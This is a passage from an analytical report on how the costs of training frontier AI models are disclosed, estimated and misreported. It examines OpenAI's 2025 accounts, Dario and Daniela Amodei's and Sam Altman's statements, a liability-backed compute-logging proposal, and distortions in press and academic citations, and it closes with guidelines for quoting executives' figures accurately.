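OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 also became public through the press. The writer Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by capefearadvisors on Anthropic's share sale. The series treats the figures "as reported, not filed". OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, almost three times as much, so net loss is again a poor guide to spending.

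The audit makes these numbers more reliable than a leaked budget. But OpenAI didn't publish them to sell shares, so it doesn't have the same liability for them as it would for a prospectus. Readers also have to trust that the journalists copied and understood them correctly.

A $10 billion run would have been 29% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, so the total alone can't exclude one. You's estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year allows a tighter limit. If research spending grew at that rate from $5 billion in 2024, it reached about $15 billion in 2025. A $1 billion run would have taken 7% of this and a $10 billion run 67%, about seven times the share that all final runs took the year before. A $10 billion run is therefore very unlikely, though the $15 billion figure rests on an estimate and a growth rate rather than a reported expense.

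The accounts are more useful for testing Altman's remark from August 2025 that "if we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company". OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.92 billion, or 62% of the $34 billion it spent. Training would have had to cost that much for the company to break even without it, and more for the company to be "very profitable". Research compute cost $15 billion, which is less than the loss. OpenAI's spending with Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, was also less than the loss, at roughly $17 billion, and included much of the cost of serving customers.

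The remark could still be true if Altman was counting research staff and payments to other suppliers as training. He may also have been thinking of the months before he spoke, or leaving out costs such as shares granted to employees. But if "training" has its ordinary meaning of paying for computers to train models, the full-year accounts don't support him.

Outsiders can also estimate computing use from chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much computing five leading developers, including OpenAI, use for research, training and serving customers. Such estimates don't depend on how a company classifies its expenses, but they carry no legal liability and the company has no duty to correct them.

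### Compute records with legal liability

Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies report physical quantities under the same legal rules as their accounts. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, and the cost of models is incidental. Each company would log the chip-hours, chip type and dates of every computing job, then publish a breakdown of its computing use, perhaps every two weeks. These disclosures would first go into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Later they would move to "a channel with real liability", such as financial disclosures, and an outside auditor would check them.

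Dean and Larsen expect the threat of liability to work mostly inside the company, because a chief executive and board who might be punished for a false figure would want their staff to check it first. They concede that executives could still lie and that employees could hide work from the leadership. A company could also move research to computers outside the log or label it as something else. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version of the scheme would not withstand such evasion, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

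The published summary would combine experiments and final runs in one category, so the public still couldn't work out the cost of a model from it. But an auditor with access to the log could add up the chip-hours of a single run and convert them into dollars using the company's rental contracts.

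## Speakers' interests and errors in reporting

Most executives' figures for training costs come from interviews, where the speaker often has something to sell or argue for. Few appear in a prospectus or in court. Most people read them later in an article about the interview. Even a true figure can mislead, either in the way the executive presents it or in the way the article reports it.

### High figures and the need for capital

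A high training cost gives investors a reason to invest heavily and potential rivals a reason to stay away. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that nobody challenged the industry's high cost projections because they suited everyone involved. The projections made the leading companies look hard to copy and justified a higher valuation at the next funding round. Cloud companies gained too. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, which spent much of its money on their computing services, so a more expensive model brought them more revenue.

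This may explain why nobody in the industry objected to high forecasts, but only outside estimates can show whether the forecasts were wrong. By those estimates, Amodei's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were too high, as one would expect if Grogan's argument is right. But someone who sincerely expected AI to advance faster than it did would also have made forecasts that were too high.

Amodei had a possible financial motive in his June 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs one of the world's largest investment funds, but the order of the conversation makes his remarks look less self-interested. Tangen asked how far off artificial general intelligence was, and Amodei answered with the spending he thought it would take. Tangen then apparently brought up Anthropic's finances himself, remarking that the company didn't have that much money. Shortly after discussing $10 billion models, Amodei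 said that Anthropic was "always interested in getting to the next level of scale", according to a machine transcript of the Norges Bank Investment Management podcast.

At the Bloomberg Tech conference on 4 June 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, linked training costs to raising capital. Three days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had confidentially filed for a share sale. She told Shirin Ghaffary that there was "a really big upfront cost" for training models and for inference (running a finished model for users). Her "guess" was that the leading companies would need access to capital, and she thought the public market suited that need. In a longer extract in CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on AI capital requirements*, she also says that Anthropic had been open about this from the start.

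She gave no dollar figure in that answer, but Anthropic's later filings mostly support her. In the first nine months of 2026, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, so it could pay its current bills. But it owes $69.8 billion under purchase commitments and leases over the following 12 months, more than ten times that surplus. It may well need outside capital, even if its president stands to gain from saying so.

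The PYMNTS headline *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026) leaves out inference costs and states as fact what the president offered as a guess about why companies go public. The omission did little harm, since Anthropic spent most of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on research and development.

Altman was answering a question about Indian start-ups with $10 million when he said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI. The remark could have discouraged rivals, but it was a reasonable answer for a budget of that size.

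### Low figures and policy arguments

In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek had not shown export controls on chips to be a failure. He supported this by writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which made DeepSeek's low figure look less remarkable. Two months later, he used a much larger figure to support his explanation to the Council on Foreign Relations of how AI improves with scale, describing models that cost $10 billion to train, "which now we're getting to".

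Both statements can be true because he was describing different things. In the essay, as quoted by the technology site BGR, he called Sonnet "a mid-sized model" and wrote, "I can only speak for Anthropic". At the council, he was describing a trend that he and his colleagues had begun measuring when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and $10 billion was the far end of it.

His April 2024 figure for current models also overlaps with the estimate for Sonnet. Given the "factor two or three" that The Decoder quotes, the April figure could be as low as $33 million, and Sonnet probably cost between $20 million and $45 million.

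The Tangen interview is a better test, because Amodei discussed both training costs and Anthropic's next model in it. He said that by the time the podcast aired, Anthropic would have released what would probably be the most powerful model in the world. This was almost certainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that month. A few minutes later he said that current models cost $100 million to train and that those in training cost about $1 billion. Listeners could easily have concluded that the model he was promoting had cost at least $100 million, but by his own later account it had cost less than half that.

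Amodei made his argument about falling costs before he responded to DeepSeek. When Tangen asked about Mistral's cheaper models, Amodei said that companies could "do more with less" but could do even more with greater resources. He made the same case in the essay seven months later, arguing that as a given level of ability gets cheaper, companies build more capable models instead of spending less.

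Patel and colleagues point out that a company can raise billions even if a training run costs tens of millions, because it also has to pay for experiments, data and staff. They write that Anthropic was raising "tens of billions from Amazon". Grogan counts $8 billion in commitments by then, but the argument also holds for that smaller sum.

Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP supported its call for a lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It may also have appealed to investors, because it made Anthropic look efficient while its share sale was pending.

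Anthropic may simply have had evidence relevant to a law and published it. The lower threshold would also cover more of Anthropic's own models, which a company would not obviously want. But a cynic could suspect Anthropic of wanting to cover smaller rivals as well, since a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million. If Anthropic had announced a very high figure, the same cynic could have said it was trying to impress investors with its scale. When almost any figure would serve some interest, identifying that interest does little to establish whether the figure is true.

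Interests probably have more influence on which true figure a speaker chooses. Amodei could have made American costs look higher by comparing DeepSeek's model with a larger Claude model. Sonnet was a fair choice because he thought it was closer in ability, but it also helped his argument. A reader who suspects a motive can look for figures on other models or costs the speaker could have mentioned.

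### From the interview to the headline

Neither speaker names a model in the part of the Tangen interview about costs. The machine transcript doesn't separate the two speakers, but "so now a model would cost 100 million" is probably Tangen's question. Amodei answers, "right now, a hundred million."

Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* quotes Amodei's answer accurately, but introduces it by saying that "current models like ChatGPT-4o only cost about $100 million". GPT-4o was OpenAI's model, and Amodei had no access to OpenAI's bills, so anyone who repeats the article will credit him with inside knowledge of a competitor. The article also says that models in development can cost "up to" $1 billion, whereas Amodei gave a central estimate, "more like a billion". It then omits "more than" from Altman's remark about GPT-4.

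In *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?*, Shibu (2024) states Amodei's figure too generally, without tying it to a particular model. She writes in her summary that training AI takes about $100 million "at the lower end of the spectrum", but Amodei gave that sum for the models of the day and didn't call it a minimum, and many smaller models cost far less. Shibu then compares the cost with the $59 million that an average US start-up raised in a late funding round. This makes the barrier to new companies look higher than Amodei's words did, although she also quotes his expectation of "an ecosystem for small models".

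The interview was still causing confusion more than a year later. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* says Amodei projected that a new model could cost "upwards of $100 billion", and that his claims were "completely shot down" by the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1. This wording makes $100 billion a minimum, but it was the top of his range. He was also predicting how much companies would spend on their largest models, and a cheap model from another company can't disprove that.

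Dario Amodei's answer to Lex Fridman in November 2024 led to two incompatible reports. In the podcast transcript, he goes from discussing models at "roughly 1 billion scale" to discussing clusters that cost $100 billion.

DCD reported this as a remark about the growth of data centers. It quoted Amodei almost word for word and reasonably added dollar signs that the transcript lacks. Marketing AI Institute's *Inside Anthropic's AI Development* reported it as a remark about training runs, with the cost "to train a single model" rising to perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. It kept Amodei's "guesses" and "may" but added the phrase "training run".

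The two articles could lead readers to expect very different costs for a training run in 2026. If $10 billion is the price of a cluster, it buys about 333,000 chips at $30,000 each. Using all of them for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $1.4 billion, about a seventh of the cost if the $10 billion refers to the training run itself. The transcript doesn't show which article is right.

Marketing AI Institute also quotes its founder's argument that executives' predictions about AI progress can be trusted because they are staking their reputations and would probably hedge more if they were lying. This too is an argument from motive, but it favours the speaker. It is odd to apply it to Amodei's answer about costs, which he hedges by saying "I would guess" twice and allowing for a factor of three in either direction.

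### How a forecast changed in research papers

Researchers also quote executives, and a paper can present a spoken guess as more precise than it was. The table shows how two later papers reported what Amodei told Klein in April 2024.

| Version | Current models | Models in training | 2025 and 2026 | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2024 | $100 million, "plus or minus factor two or three" | "Closer in cost to $1 billion" | "More towards $5 or $10 billion" | Chips multiplied by rental time |
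| Cottier and colleagues, May 2024 | Not mentioned | Close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 | "Up to ten billion-dollar training runs" | Amortized cost |
| Grogan, March 2026 | Approximately $100 million | Approximately $1 billion | $5 billion to $10 billion per run | Not stated |

Cottier and colleagues cite the interview itself, but they added the description of the cost as amortized. Their wording for the later years is also ambiguous. "Up to ten billion-dollar training runs" could mean runs costing $10 billion each, as Amodei intended, or up to ten runs costing $1 billion each.

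In Grogan's paper, the forecast's margin of error, a factor of two or three, appears only as "approximately". Grogan also writes that independent academic analysis "confirmed the underlying trend", and gives growth of 2.4 times a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found. Starting from $100 million in 2024, that rate leads to about $580 million in 2026, far below $5 billion, so it confirms only that costs were rising.

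A few paragraphs later, Grogan restates the projection as $100 million in 2024, $1 billion in 2025 and $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Amodei had expected some of the billion-dollar models in 2024 and had given the $5 billion to $10 billion range for both 2025 and 2026. Grogan extends the simplified series towards a trillion dollars, then treats DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million as refuting it. ITPro made the same mistake with a different DeepSeek figure.

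The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a TIME article in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of Claude 3 between $30 million and $300 million and declined to be more specific. In the same quotation, he predicted that frontier models would cost about $1 billion to train in 2024, with $10 billion as the next step in the trend. The paper preserves the uncertainty but calls these sums his "investment plans", although they were a cost range and a prediction.

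A chief executive's prediction about frontier models in general is different from a company's plan. Labelling it a plan matters because the paper bases its own predictions for future clusters and training runs partly on "corporate investment plans", and a reader would reasonably trust a company's budget more than its chief executive's guess about the industry.

Altman's statement that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million has been repeated without his name. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of the GPT and DeepSeek models, gives the costs of models like GPT-4 as "reported to be over $100 million", without saying who reported them. The paper still presents the figure as a minimum, but a reader cannot tell that it came from one vague answer at a public event.

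Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward more economical large-scale foundation models*, refer to "the hundreds of millions of dollars required for models like GPT-4". They may have had another source in mind, but the plural "hundreds" raises the minimum to $200 million.

Both papers compare GPT-4's cost with DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million, although the two figures don't cover the same costs. GPT-4 cost at least 18 times as much using Altman's minimum of $100 million, and at least 36 times as much if "hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million.

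### How to quote an executive's figure

1. Find the recording or a full transcript, and read the question as well as the answer. Check a machine transcript against the audio, because it can merge speakers and mishear names. The one of the Tangen interview has "Entropic" for Anthropic.
2. Keep the words that limit the number, such as "more than", "may" or "plus or minus a factor of three".
3. Name a model or company only if the speaker did.
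4. Say what the cost covers in the speaker's own terms, or say that the speaker didn't specify. Don't assume a standard meaning, because, as Casper and colleagues note, there is no settled method for deciding which activities to count. Mark any interpretation as your own.
5. Give the date, and say whether the run had finished, was under way or had yet to start.
6. Mention the occasion if the speaker had an obvious interest, such as a pending share sale, without implying that the figure is therefore false.
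7. Compare the figure only with others that measure the same kind of cost.

An accurate report of the Tangen interview could read: "In June 2024, Anthropic's chief executive said that a model cost about $100 million to train 'right now' and that some models in training cost 'more like a billion'. He did not name the models or say what the costs included."
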